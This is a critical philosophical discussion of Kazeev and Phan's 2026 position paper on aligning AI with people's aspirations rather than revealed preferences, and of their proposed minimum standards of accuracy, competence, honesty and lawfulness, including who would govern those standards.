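Even a fair negotiation could produce a bad standard if enough of the negotiators have bad values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise this objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and argue that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The gap between these figures supports distinguishing aspirations from revealed preferences, since many parents evidently hit their children without thinking it necessary. But where most parents do think it necessary, asking about their values would not help, and they might agree that physical punishment is acceptable.

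Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that children are affected too, and that a child could reasonably reject a rule that lets adults hit her. This is a good objection to a negotiation that includes only parents. However, small children can't negotiate, so an adult would have to speak for them, and the result would depend on which adult did.

Kazeev and Phan propose non-negotiable minimum standards for AI systems. A system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these standards, it should adapt to different cultures, for example in how much weight its career advice gives to family. Kazeev and Phan expect critics to call the standards a product of Western thought, and they accept that any defence of them comes from some tradition. They reply that each standard can be tested by something other than popularity: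 accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

These tests are a good reason to keep false medical claims out of a model, however many users like them. They are less useful against the values that most worry Kazeev and Phan, who say that views about gender roles have no such external test. An assistant could accurately, honestly and lawfully tell a woman how to be the obedient wife her community expects, and if that is her goal, it would also be competent. To exclude misogyny, as they want to, Kazeev and Phan would have to add something like equality to the floor, but people disagree about equality too.

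Kazeev and Phan also distinguish whether a procedure is legitimate from whether the norms it produces are good, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They would publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They add that public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But people who can challenge a rule can't necessarily change it, and Kazeev and Phan don't say who would decide the challenges. If the developers did, a few companies would set the limits on what everyone else may agree to. If the public voted on them, a majority that approved of hitting children could vote to allow it.
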